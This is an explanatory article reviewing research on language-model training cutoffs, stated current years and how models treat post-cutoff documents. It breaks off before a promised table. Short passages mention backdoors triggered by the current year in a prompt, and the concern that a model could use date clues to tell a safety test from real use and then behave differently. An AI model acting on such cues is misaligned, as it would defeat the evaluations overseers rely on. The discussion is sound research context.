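# How Language Models Should Reason About Document Dates and Their Own Training Cutoff

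## What is a training cutoff, and why does a document's date matter?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of existing writing, and the latest date of that writing is the model's training cutoff. People then use the model for months or years, asking it about events that happened after the cutoff and giving it documents written after training ended. The model may treat such a document as news, a mistake or an invention, depending a good deal on what it assumes today's date is.

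### How developers make a model, and why its memory stops

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual stages of building a model. Developers first collect text, much of it from the internet, and clean it by removing duplicates and harmful material. Training then begins with pre-training, in which the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections when it predicts wrongly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers improve it through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, developers reward some outputs and penalise others, based on the preferences of human raters or, in fields such as mathematics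 and programming, on whether the answer is correct.

A model's memory is what it can state from training alone, with no documents provided. Training adjusts the strengths of the model's connections but doesn't store dated records, so the model can't look up its latest record and can only infer where its memory ends.

Most developers publish little about their training text. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes nearly everything, and so Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, can show what a cutoff consists of. They pre-trained their models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Web pages make up 76% of the text and run to 31 December 2024. Academic documents in PDF form, another 14%, also run to December 2024. But a collection of mathematical web pages stops in September 2024, a set of papers from the preprint server arXiv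 in April 2023, and the copy of Wikipedia in March 2023. Going by the pre-training text, then, the training cutoff is December 2024, while the encyclopedia inside it is 21 months older. (Web pages from 2024 will have repeated some of what Wikipedia added in between.)

The larger Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days to go from the start of training to evaluation. Pre-training and the two shorter stages after it took 47 days, and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took 9. The paper came out about a year after the newest web pages in its training data, so the training runs account for perhaps a sixth of the gap. Filtering the text, running small trials and testing presumably took up much of the rest.

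Developers cannot cheaply close the gap between a model's training cutoff and the present by training a new model from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system that way at hundreds of millions of dollars, and notes that developers instead keep their systems current with further fine-tuning and databases of recent facts. Anthropic's specifications page, *Claude Opus 5*, lists a training cutoff of May 2026, a release date of 24 July 2026 and a retirement date no earlier than 24 July 2027. The model's knowledge was therefore about two months old at release and will be about fourteen months old by the earliest possible retirement date. Gemini 3 Pro was further behind when Google released it in November 2025, since Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* puts the end of its knowledge at January of that year.

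Some developers give two dates. Anthropic, for example, distinguishes a model's training cutoff from its reliable knowledge cutoff, the date up to which its knowledge is most extensive and dependable. Claude Sonnet 4.5's training text runs to July 2025, but its reliable knowledge cutoff is January 2025. What a model can recall may not match either date.

### How later information reaches a model

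A model's context is everything in front of it during a conversation, including the user's messages, any attached documents, and the developer's instructions. The developer's opening instructions are called the system prompt, which Anthropic (2026) describes as "standing instructions". The model has no clock, so developers often state the current date in the system prompt. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company's website and phone apps give Claude the date at the start of every conversation, but that updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, the interface through which other firms build Claude into their products. A firm that uses the API should therefore supply the date itself, or the model may have to guess.

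A system prompt can also tell a model about recent events. Simon Willison, a programmer who follows these prompts closely, noticed that the one for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. He explains that without this line the model would deny that Trump was president, partly because it had learned of Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Yet Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6* lists a knowledge cutoff of May 2025, and Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says the training text ends in August 2025, so the model had learned from text written months after the inauguration. Perhaps several years of older text outweighed a few months of newer text, or perhaps Anthropic kept a line that only earlier models had needed. Either way, a model can have a poor memory of an event that happened before its cutoff.

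In the system prompt for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also described events after the training cutoff. Willison reproduces part of this notice, which concerns export controls and a suspension. Anthropic instructs the model to confirm these events if asked and, if it can search, to check for anything newer. Checking matters because a notice in a system prompt goes out of date too.

Retrieval is the more general remedy. Software fetches documents, for example from the web or a company's own files, and places them in the model's context. OpenAI recommends both kinds of search to bridge the gap between a training cutoff and current events, and describes the effect as "real-time awareness". That phrase overstates the effect, because the model, or the program around it, must first start a search. The model must then identify the result as newer than its training data and use it where the two disagree.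 Retrieval also doesn't change what the model learned in training, so the newer information is missing from a new conversation unless the software fetches the documents again.

### The three dates

Three dates matter when a model reads a document: the training cutoff, the present date, and the document date. The document date is the date given on the document. It may be when the document was published or later revised, when some data was collected, or when the event it describes took place, and it may be false.

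Suppose that a model has a training cutoff of June 2026 and is released in September. (Claude Fable 5.1 is a close match. Anthropic lists its knowledge cutoff as June 2026 and, in its *Release notes*, its launch date as 1 September 2026.) On 5 December, a user pastes in an article dated 14 October, which reports that a country's finance minister has resigned and names her successor. The user asks who the finance minister is.

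Going by its training data alone, the model would name the old minister, which was the right answer in June. The article is four months newer than the training cutoff, so the training data would not mention her resignation even if it had happened, and its absence is no reason to doubt the article. But the article is already seven weeks old, and the successor may have left too. A good answer names the successor and says that this was the position in mid-October. If the model can search, it should check for anything later before answering.

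If the model isn't told that it is December, it can still infer that the present is later than its cutoff, since nobody could have used it before its training text existed. The gap is probably several months, since release takes time and people use a model for a year or more afterward. But its training text doesn't mention the September launch, which came after the cutoff, and the newest models it describes are older. A model that mistakes the end of its training text for the present will conclude that it is the summer of 2026, and the October article will seem to be dated in the future.

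The table lists the possible orders for this model. The "supposed present" is the date the model has been told or has assumed, which may differ from the actual date.

| Order, earliest first | Example, with a cutoff of June 2026 | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Document, cutoff, present | An article of March 2026, read in December 2026 | Memory may cover the subject and can help to check the article. Both may be out of date. |
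| Cutoff, document, present | An article of October 2026, read in December 2026 | An ordinary post-cutoff document. Memory can neither confirm nor rule out new events in it. |
| Cutoff, supposed present, document | An article of October 2026, when the model assumes that it is July 2026 | The supposed present is too early, or the document date is false, mistaken or refers to something planned. |
| Supposed present before cutoff, document anywhere | A system prompt that gives the date as January 2026 | The supposed present cannot be real. The prompt may be old or wrong, or someone may have set an earlier date on purpose. |

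The third row causes much of the trouble, because a document dated after what the model takes to be the present may be a forgery, or it may be the best available sign that the model has the wrong date. The date can also have a harmless explanation. Magazines often carry the date of a coming month, and a conference programme carries the date of an event that hasn't happened yet.

In the last row, the model's memory contains text from after the date in the prompt, which shows that something is wrong. Researchers sometimes create this mismatch deliberately. In a backtest, they ask for forecasts of past events and require the forecaster to use only what people knew at an earlier date.

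### Three errors, and why they pull against each other

A model can go wrong with dates by answering from outdated memory. In the example, it would name the old minister, either because it never searched or because it read the article and still answered from memory. The same error can occur with questions about who holds an office, which version of a program is the latest, or what a law requires. The user often has no warning, because an outdated answer reads just like a current one.

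The opposite failure is to reject a genuine new document. The model detects that an article conflicts with its training data or with the date it assumes, and treats the article as fiction, satire or part of a test. Gemini 3 Pro made a similar mistake in November 2025, when it would not accept one user's statement that the year was 2025. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) lists needless refusals of this sort among the harms of a wrong notion of the current time. Retrieval alone doesn't prevent this failure, because the model can dismiss search results as invented too.

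A model can also accept a false date or a false document. Anyone can type "October 2026" on an invented news story, and an old page can get a new date when its owner edits a single line. Someone can also manipulate a model by misstating the present date. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite earlier research on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular cue. In that research the cue was the current year, so anyone who controls the year in the prompt can trigger the behaviour.

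The simplest fixes trade one of these errors for another. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model retrieves 100 post-cutoff documents, 5 of them false. If it is told to trust whatever it retrieves, it never falls back on stale memory or rejects a genuine document, but it accepts all 5 false ones. If it is told to reject whatever its memory cannot confirm, it avoids those 5 but also rejects the 95 genuine ones, and then very likely answers from stale memory. Any rule that treats all new documents alike has the same problem. Ending every answer with a warning that the information may be out of date would mislead fewer people about facts that change, such as who is a minister, but it would also cast doubt on facts that don't, such as the boiling point of water.

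A model can reduce all three errors together by using evidence that separates true documents from false ones. It can consider where a document came from, whether independent sources agree with it, and whether its claims could have come true since the cutoff. When such evidence is lacking, the right balance between the errors depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Trusting an article's date does little harm when someone wants a summary, but it could cause large losses when a program moves money based on a news report.

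### Knowing one's place in time

Situational awareness is researchers' term for a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes it as the skill of identifying which general knowledge applies to the model and the setting it runs in, and using that knowledge to choose what to do, and treats this skill as a matter of degree. Behavioural tests can measure it, and the term does not imply that the model is conscious.

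*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023) gives a stricter definition. A situationally aware model knows in technical detail how developers build and test models like it, can recognise which stage of that process it is in, and knows that these facts apply to itself. The paper explains the last condition with a story about the actor Brad Pitt, who wakes with total amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He will not look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt.

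The story from Berglund and colleagues also applies to dates, though they do not use it that way. A model can correctly explain that language models have training cutoffs, that companies release them months later, and that people use them for a year or more after that. The same model, on reading an article from four months after its own cutoff, can still fail to apply these facts to itself and call the article impossible. In this sense, knowing one's place in time is a fairly basic part of situational awareness, since it requires no technical knowledge of how training works.

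Developers have reason to want models to have situational awareness. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), Anthropic's description of how its models should behave, attributes most foreseeable cases of unsafe or unhelpful models to a few causes, including a model's limited knowledge of itself, the world or the context in which people are using it. But Berglund and colleagues were concerned that a model with situational awareness could tell a safety test from real use, and so behave well in the test and differently afterwards. Dates are among the clues it could use. If a prompt gives a current date earlier than the model's own cutoff, that date cannot be the real one, and a model with a good sense of time is better able to notice.

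## Do models know when their own knowledge ends?

A model can identify a date in its prompt as earlier than its training cutoff only if it can estimate that cutoff. When researchers ask models for their cutoff, most give a date that is too early, sometimes by more than two years. Even a model that gives the right date can be wrong about which earlier facts it has learned.

### Why the edge is blurred

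People keep writing about events for years after they happen. An election leads to news reports in the week of the vote, and later to court rulings, memoirs, encyclopedia articles and histories. A model's training data leaves out whatever was written after the cutoff, so the model learns much less about the last months before that date than it would have learned from text collected a few years later.

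Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose that each month's events produce 100 web pages in that month and 10 more in each of the next 60 months, for a total of 700. A model with a training cutoff at the end of June 2026 would have seen all 700 pages about June 2021, 220 about June 2025 and only 100 about June 2026. If it counted a month as covered only when it had seen at least 350 pages about it, it would place its cutoff in May 2024, 25 months too early. Models don't apply an explicit rule like this, but any estimate based on how much a model remembers about each month will also tend to be too early unless the model corrects for having seen fewer pages about recent months.

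Real models show this kind of slope. In *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, Shankar (2026) tested Claude and GPT models with eight-option multiple-choice questions about daily events listed in Wikipedia. GPT-5.4's errors rose gradually around its cutoff. Shankar attributes this partly to the scarcity of recent events in the training text and partly to good guesses about events soon after the cutoff.

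Old pages also make a model's cutoff less clear, because a web crawl made in 2023 includes pages that nobody has updated since 2016. The parts of a training set may also end at different dates, as they do in Olmo 3, and post-training can add newer material. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) notes that a published cutoff may refer only to pre-training, and that the user preferences developers collect afterward can leak a little information about later events.

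Most of these effects would lead a model to place its cutoff too early, and most models do. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) lists the cutoffs that developers state alongside the ones that models give when asked. Developers had stated a cutoff for 23 of the 35 models. Seventeen of those 23 gave an earlier date than their developer, six gave the same date, and none gave a later one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, gave September 2022, 19 months before the cutoff Anthropic stated.

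Thin coverage can hardly explain the largest errors. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave its cutoff as September 2021, nearly three years before the date OpenAI states. September 2021 is the cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the generation of models behind the original ChatGPT. The web presumably contains many copies of that model's statements about itself, and a newer model trained on those pages could pick up the date from them. The four Llama models on the list, by contrast, gave exactly the month Meta publishes, which suggests that Meta trained them to give that date.

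### Measuring the cutoff from outside

One way to find a model's cutoff without asking it is to measure how well it predicts text from different dates. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, the perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A model that gave every token a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10. If a model learned from the March 2020 version of a Wikipedia page, its perplexity should be lower on that version than on earlier or later ones.

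The researchers collected a version of about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia pages for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. For each month, they measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every page, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results, and averaged the rest. They called the month with the lowest average the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. They ran a similar test on New York Times articles, using 500 from each month between January 2016 and July 2020.

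They tested eight models and model families, all now old, whose training text was public or at least described. Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J were trained on a collection called the Pile. Their effective cutoff was March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. Their perplexity on the news articles also began to rise in early 2020, when the Pile's web pages end. RedPajama's training text included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but its effective cutoff was in mid-2019.

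To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of training text for near-copies of the Wikipedia pages. In RedPajama's training set, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023, mostly from web crawls. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software had missed copies that differed only in spacing or small edits. Another model, FalconRW, was trained without any pages from Wikipedia's own site but still learned Wikipedia text from copies on other sites. Its effective cutoff was around January 2020.

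A model's effective cutoff depends on how many copies of a text it was trained on, as well as the date of the newest copy. The Pile, Pythia's training set, includes the 2020 Wikipedia three times by design. A version of Pythia trained without the repeats had an earlier effective cutoff.

RedPajama's effective cutoff of 2019 means that it predicts wording from 2019 best, but it could still have learned facts from 2022. The method also needs the probability that a model gives to each token, so it works only on open models, as Pęzik and colleagues point out.

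LLMLagBench avoids both problems by asking about dated events. Pęzik and colleagues began with about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft about 8,400 questions. They checked these by hand and kept 1,713, or about seven a week. They removed questions that a model could answer without news of the event, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. One sample question asks who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They instructed each model not to speculate and to say when it didn't know. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one, and its scores on 500 questions closely matched those of two human annotators.

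The researchers then put each model's scores in date order and looked for sudden drops with an algorithm called PELT. It divides the scores into stretches, each with its own average, and picks the division that minimizes the total error of those averages plus a penalty for each break. The penalty makes the algorithm less likely to add breaks that only fit noise. The table gives results for some of the models.

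| Model | Developer's cutoff | Cutoff the model gives | Breaks found | Refusals after the last break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 | 96% |
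| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |

For most of these models, the last break comes within about three months of the cutoff date given by the developer. The exception is gpt-oss-120b, whose scores fell ten months before that date. Many models also have an earlier, smaller drop. Claude Sonnet 4's scores averaged 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues call the earlier drops partial cutoffs and suggest that they mark the ends of different stages of training.

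That explanation is doubtful for the February 2023 break. In eleven models from nine developers, the algorithm put the first break on 19 or 26 February. Nine developers are unlikely to have ended a stage of training in the same fortnight. A shared cause is more plausible, such as harder questions from that point on or a change in the web text they all collect. The last break is better evidence of a cutoff, since it differs from model to model and usually falls near the published cutoff.

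Refusal rates also vary widely between models. After its break, gpt-oss-120b still attempted about two thirds of the questions and averaged only 0.19. Among the small models Pęzik and colleagues tested, Gemma 3 4B refused 13% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 81%, and Ministral 8B 92%. They conclude that small models are more likely to invent answers about recent events, but given this range, how a developer trains a model to handle doubt seems to matter more than its size.

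### How far to trust a published cutoff

Jozefiak's *How stale is your AI?* found published cutoffs for only 10 of 20 current models in September 2026. Developers publish a cutoff to tell users when answers may become unreliable, and Paleka and colleagues warn against reading it as a guarantee that the model knows nothing after that date.

Their example is the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. OpenAI gives its cutoff as October 2023, and the model gave the same date and denied knowing of anything later. When the researchers asked when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting. When they changed only the system prompt, adding that its cutoff was November 2023, it answered that the two had met in San Francisco on 15 November. That meeting was not public knowledge until 8 November.

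Paleka and colleagues concede that this may have been a guess, because the press was already discussing a possible visit in October. Either way, the model's answer depended on the cutoff it assumed. So a model that refuses a question may still be able to give a useful answer, and a developer who supplies the wrong cutoff can change which questions it answers. For tests that need events unknown to a model, the researchers suggest using events from at least a few months after the stated cutoff. The release date is a firmer limit, provided that nobody has added later news to the system prompt.

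A published cutoff can also be later than the point where a model's usable knowledge ends. Anthropic lists a cutoff of May 2026 for Claude Opus 5, but on Shankar's quizzes, including one on versions of programming packages, the model seemed to know no more than earlier Claude models with a January cutoff. If so, its usable knowledge was about six months old at its release in July, rather than two. These are one person's estimates, and Anthropic may well have included text up to May, which a quiz could miss if there was little of it.

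### What models know and what they claim to know

A model that refuses a question about a recent event implies that its knowledge ends before that event. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás et al., 2025) recorded refusals and accuracy for nine models on a test of more than 23,000 questions about notable events between 2015 and April 2025, covering global events and events in 22 countries. Accuracy was fairly stable for events up to 2022. For events from 2023 to 2025, accuracy fell sharply and most of the models refused much more often.

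Since the models' stated cutoffs ran from 2023 to August 2024, this is roughly what we would expect if refusals tracked the limits of each model's knowledge. But the last period includes events from both before and after those cutoffs, so we can't tell from the results whether refusals start in the right month. Sabiá-3, from the Brazilian company Maritaca AI, refused unusually often even on events before its cutoff, which lowered its score.

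Almeida and colleagues also found that accuracy varied widely by country. Even for events before 2023, it was 40 percentage points lower for the worst-covered country than for the United States. A model's knowledge of some countries therefore has gaps from long before its cutoff, and its failure to recall an event there is weak evidence of when the event happened.

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures models' knowledge separately from their claims about it. It uses 2,226 dated facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026. Of these, 1,353 are monthly economic figures such as inflation and exchange rates, 540 are month-end share prices, and 333 are Federal Reserve interest-rate outcomes.

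The researchers measured knowledge by asking the model for a value. For inflation in June 2023, it had to choose between 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%. To measure what the model claimed to know, they listed each value twice, once with a statement that the model knew it and once with an admission that it was guessing, so one choice showed both the answer and the claim. They told the model to recall the value in one version of this question and to predict it in another. In a third version, they again asked for a prediction, but told the model to assume that it was the last day of the month before the one in question.

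Many of the facts are easy to guess. When scoring knowledge, the researchers therefore left out the 47% of numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure. Because the Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of months, the researchers also scored rises, cuts and unchanged months separately and averaged the three scores, so a model that always answered "unchanged" would score only a third. Blind guessing would succeed about 27% of the time on the remaining 1,340 facts.

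The table shows their results for four leading models and two small ones, and adds an estimate of the share of facts each model knows, excluding lucky guesses. If a model knows a share k of the facts and guesses blindly at the rest, its accuracy is k + 0.27(1 − k), so k is (accuracy − 0.27) / 0.73.

| Model | Correct answers | Estimated share known | Share it claims to know | Correct when it says it doesn't know |
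|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 67% | 38% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 37% | 28% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 32% | 20% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 22% | 48% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 14% | 69% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 12% | 71% | 31% |

Qian and colleagues compare how much models claim to know with how much they answer correctly. By this measure, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o greatly under-report their knowledge, while Llama 3.3 over-claims only slightly. When lucky guesses are excluded, GPT-5 still under-reports by a wide margin, but the gap for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o shrinks to roughly ten points. Llama 3.3 then claims more than twice as much knowledge as it has, and the two Qwen models claim at least five times as much as they have.

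The estimate is rough, since a model may remember a share price approximately without knowing the exact figure. The claims also cover all 2,226 facts, including the easy ones, while accuracy covers only the 1,340. Neither problem looks large enough to explain GPT-5's gap or the Qwen models' gaps.

GPT-5 was right about 61% of the facts that it said it didn't know. It denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then chose the correct $55.51 as its best guess. Share prices account for much of its under-reporting, as it claimed to know 5% of them but got 59% right. On interest-rate decisions, the models' claims were much closer to their accuracy. Perhaps training discourages models from stating exact figures. Recognising a number among four options is also easier than producing it unaided, so "I don't know" might be a fair answer to the same question without options.

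The claims still predict accuracy to some extent. GPT-5 was right 95% of the time when it claimed to know, and GPT-4o was right 83% of the time when it claimed to know and 34% when it did not.

Qian and colleagues also estimated when each model's knowledge ends, using the last quarter for which its accuracy stayed above the midpoint between chance and its accuracy for 2015 to 2020. For GPT-5 this was the third quarter of 2024, which matches OpenAI's published September cutoff. GPT-5 also stopped claiming to know things in that quarter, and it disclaimed almost every later fact. It correctly identifies where its knowledge ends but greatly underestimates what it remembers from before then.

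Llama 3.3 has the opposite fault. Its accuracy falls towards chance after the second quarter of 2021, but its claims continue for seven more quarters, until early 2023. For DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o, the gap is only one quarter, although a lower threshold widens GPT-4o's gap to six.

Llama 3.3's training text extends beyond 2021. On the news questions in LLMLagBench, the model did well until February 2023 and moderately well until September of that year. Far more people write about world news than about monthly exchange rates, so a model's knowledge of one subject can end two years before its knowledge of another. A single cutoff date, even an accurate one, doesn't show which subjects the model has less recent knowledge of.

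Instructions can change what a model claims to know without changing its knowledge. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as of a past date, as researchers do in backtests, its claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed.

### Which version a model takes itself to be

A model's cutoff is also evidence about which model it is. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models, without a system prompt, which model they thought they were, and let them give several guesses with a probability for each. They identified their family (such as Claude or ChatGPT), but not their tier (such as Haiku, Sonnet or Opus) or their version (such as Opus 5 or Opus 5.5). In an ordinary chat app, the system prompt supplies these details.

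Recent models also underestimated their abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and the lower-tier Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Variengien then gave the models web access and let them write code to test themselves, but they barely revised their estimates. The revisions they did make came mostly from finding their training cutoff and reasoning that they must have been released after it.

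This reasoning is sound, but it gives only the earliest possible release date, and that date will be too early if the model underestimates its cutoff. Suppose a model has a training cutoff of June 2026 but learned so little about that spring that it places its cutoff in December 2025. It can rule out being any model released before December 2025, but not a predecessor released in February 2026. It may well identify itself as that predecessor, particularly if it learned about no newer model.

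Variengien presents these as quick experimental results, and suggests that models' self-assessments may depend more on text about earlier AI systems than on their own performance. That would also help explain why gpt-oss-120b gave the cutoff of a much older model as its own. Text written before a model's release mostly describes its predecessors, so a model that relies on such text will tend to underestimate how recent and capable it is.

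## What year does a model think it is?

A model can judge that an article is from the future only if it has some estimate of the current date. Unless someone supplies the date, that estimate has to come from training. Van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford University measured this estimate by checking which verb tense a model uses with each year and by asking the model what year it is. In finished models, both measures fall within about a year of the end of the training data. But changing one of them, for example by putting a new date in the prompt, usually doesn't change the other.

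### The year implied by verb tense

For the first measure, the researchers give a model the words "In 1960 there" and read off the probability of each possible next word. Sentences that begin this way usually continue with "was" or "were". With 2040 in place of 1960, "will" becomes more likely. The researchers add up the probabilities of "was" and "were", then those of "is", "are" and "will", and repeat this for every year from 1950 to 2050. The tense-implied year is the first year for which the past forms are less likely than the present and future ones. Here is an example with invented figures:

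| Year in the prompt | "was" or "were" | "is", "are" or "will" |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 2021 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| 2022 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| 2023 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 2024 | 0.17 | 0.75 |

This model's tense-implied year is 2023. The rows don't add up to 1 because other words can follow, but these five verbs accounted for more than 90% of the probability on average in the models the researchers tested.

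Across 13 base models, the tense-implied year missed the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years, or about 10 months. It was in an earlier year than the cutoff for eight models, the same year for four and a later year for one. The perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues missed by an average of 2.71 years on the same models. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose cutoff is December 2023, the tense measure gives 2022 and the perplexity method gives May 2019. Old copies of web pages probably distort the tense measure less because few pages from 2019 mention 2022, so most training text about 2022 comes from that year or later. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to nine months, although one model then gave January 2029.

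The tenses in the training text seem to set a model's tense-implied year. The Allen Institute trained OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, first on a large collection of web text and then on a smaller, selected one. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted which verbs followed "In [year] there" in samples of each. The counts implied 2020 for the first collection and 2024 for the second. The smaller OLMo 2 model's tense-implied year moved from 2021 after the first stage to 2023 after the second, and the larger model's moved from 2022 to 2024.

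The measure works only when the prompt contains a year. When the prompt mentioned an event instead, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", the OLMo 2 models preferred the past tense even for events after their cutoff. The models' factual answers also implied an earlier date than their verb tenses did. Asked for the latest instance of 18 recurring facts, such as the most recent Olympic host city, the base models gave the answer current at their cutoff 4% of the time and an older one 81% of the time. After fine-tuning, the models declined to answer 54% of the questions and gave the current answer to 25%.

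Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues had already found a similar lag in Llama 2 (*Set the Clock*, 2024). They had GPT-4 draft questions from Wikipedia tables and kept about 20,000, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2's training text ran to September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts of 2019.

### The year a model states

For the second measure, van Adrichem and colleagues gave each model ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and averaged the years in its answers. They gave base models unfinished sentences to complete instead. The table shows how both measures changed during training, with the standard deviation across the prompts in brackets.

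| Stage of training | OLMo 2 1B, tense-implied | OLMo 2 1B, stated | OLMo 2 7B, tense-implied | OLMo 2 7B, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage of pre-training | 2021 | 2015 (2.3) | 2022 | 2016 (3.7) |
| Second stage of pre-training | 2023 | 2011 (15.0) | 2024 | 2016 (3.8) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Little change | 2023 (0.0) | Little change | 2023 (0.0) |

Before fine-tuning, the models gave different years for different prompts and put a probability of only 4% to 6% on each answer. That is reasonable for a base model, since the document it is continuing could come from any year. After fine-tuning, the models gave 2023 every time, with a probability of 50% to 60%.

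To learn what fine-tuning contributed, the researchers repeated it on the smaller model without examples containing numbers of 1000 or more. The resulting model stated 2021 for nearly every prompt, with a probability of 19%. A control model, fine-tuned on all the examples, stated 2023 with a probability of 48%. Learning to follow instructions was therefore enough to make the answers agree, but the years in the examples helped determine which year the model stated. When the researchers added a constant to every year in the examples, the stated year shifted by the same amount, to within a year. Reusing fine-tuning examples from an older model may therefore cause a new model to state an outdated year.

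### Looking inside the model

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, 32 of them in OLMo 2 7B. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, the token's internal state. Van Adrichem and colleagues looked for a part of this state that determines the tense the model uses. They ran the model on one prompt, such as "In 1960, there", and replaced one component of the state at the year with the same component from another prompt, such as "In 2050, there". If that component determines the tense, the model should switch from "was" to "will".

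Using about 20,000 pairs of prompts, an algorithm found a component that controlled the tense from layer 4 to layer 22. The researchers tested it on about 1,000 other pairs. Swapping a random component gave the intended tense in only 14% of pairs, which is the share in which both prompts called for the same tense anyway. Values from phrases such as "In Amsterdam there" mostly failed too. Values from sums, such as "4 - 3 + 1741", worked in the early layers but not in the late ones. Apparently, the early layers detect whether a number looks like a year, and only later layers detect whether it is a date.

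In a second experiment, the researchers set the output of a few layers at one token to zero and measured how much the answer changed. For the tense task, the early layers at the year and the late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most. Earlier research found a similar pattern when models recall facts such as a country's capital. For the stated year, the important layers and tokens changed with the wording of the question. The first token was often the most influential, even when it had nothing to do with time.

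The researchers conclude that the two years come from different mechanisms. These experiments alone are fairly weak evidence for that, because they cover only one model and because the tense prompt contains a year to look up, while "What is the current year?" does not. That difference might well make the two tasks look different inside the model even if both drew on one stored date.

Other work also makes a single internal date seem unlikely. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied four models with prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They copied the internal state at the subject's name from a prompt with one year into the same prompt with another year. The answer for the first year became more likely and the answer for the second less likely, while answers for other years barely changed. A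 general signal for the year, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. The prompts stated the year, so the result may not carry over to the year a model assumes. But if a model dates its facts largely one subject at a time, there may be no single setting that would bring them all up to date.

### Attempts to move the year

Researchers were trying to adapt models to particular time periods before anyone had separated these measures. In *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023) fine-tuned a model on text from a single period, then subtracted its original weights, the numbers that set the strengths of its connections, from the new ones. The difference, which they call a time vector, improves the model's performance on text from that period. Blending the vectors for two periods also helps with text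 from the time between them, without further training.

Zhao and colleagues tried to change which year's facts a model gives. They fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 model on 5,000 questions with answers from 2022, choosing questions that it could already sometimes answer correctly. Its score for 2022 answers, which measures word overlap with the correct answers, rose from 17.2 to 27.9 out of 100, although the questions never mentioned the year. Adding "as of year 2022, the answer is" and five worked examples to the prompt instead raised the score to 27.4. Fine-tuning the model on answers from 2010 raised its score for that year to 2.8 times the original.

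Van Adrichem and colleagues then tested whether such methods change the tense-implied year along with the stated year. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B with the system prompt "The current year is 2023", then replaced 2023 with each year from 1900 to 2250. The stated year matched the new year in 94.6% of the 351 cases, but the tense-implied year matched in only 1.7% and always stayed between 2019 and 2030. A model without this fine-tuning stated the new year in 50.7% of cases, and its tense-implied year was just as hard to change.

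They also tried fine-tuning on examples with shifted years and editing the weights directly. One edit targeted sentences such as "The current year is", and the other targeted the link between years and tenses. Each cell below gives the stated year first, then the year implied by the tense.

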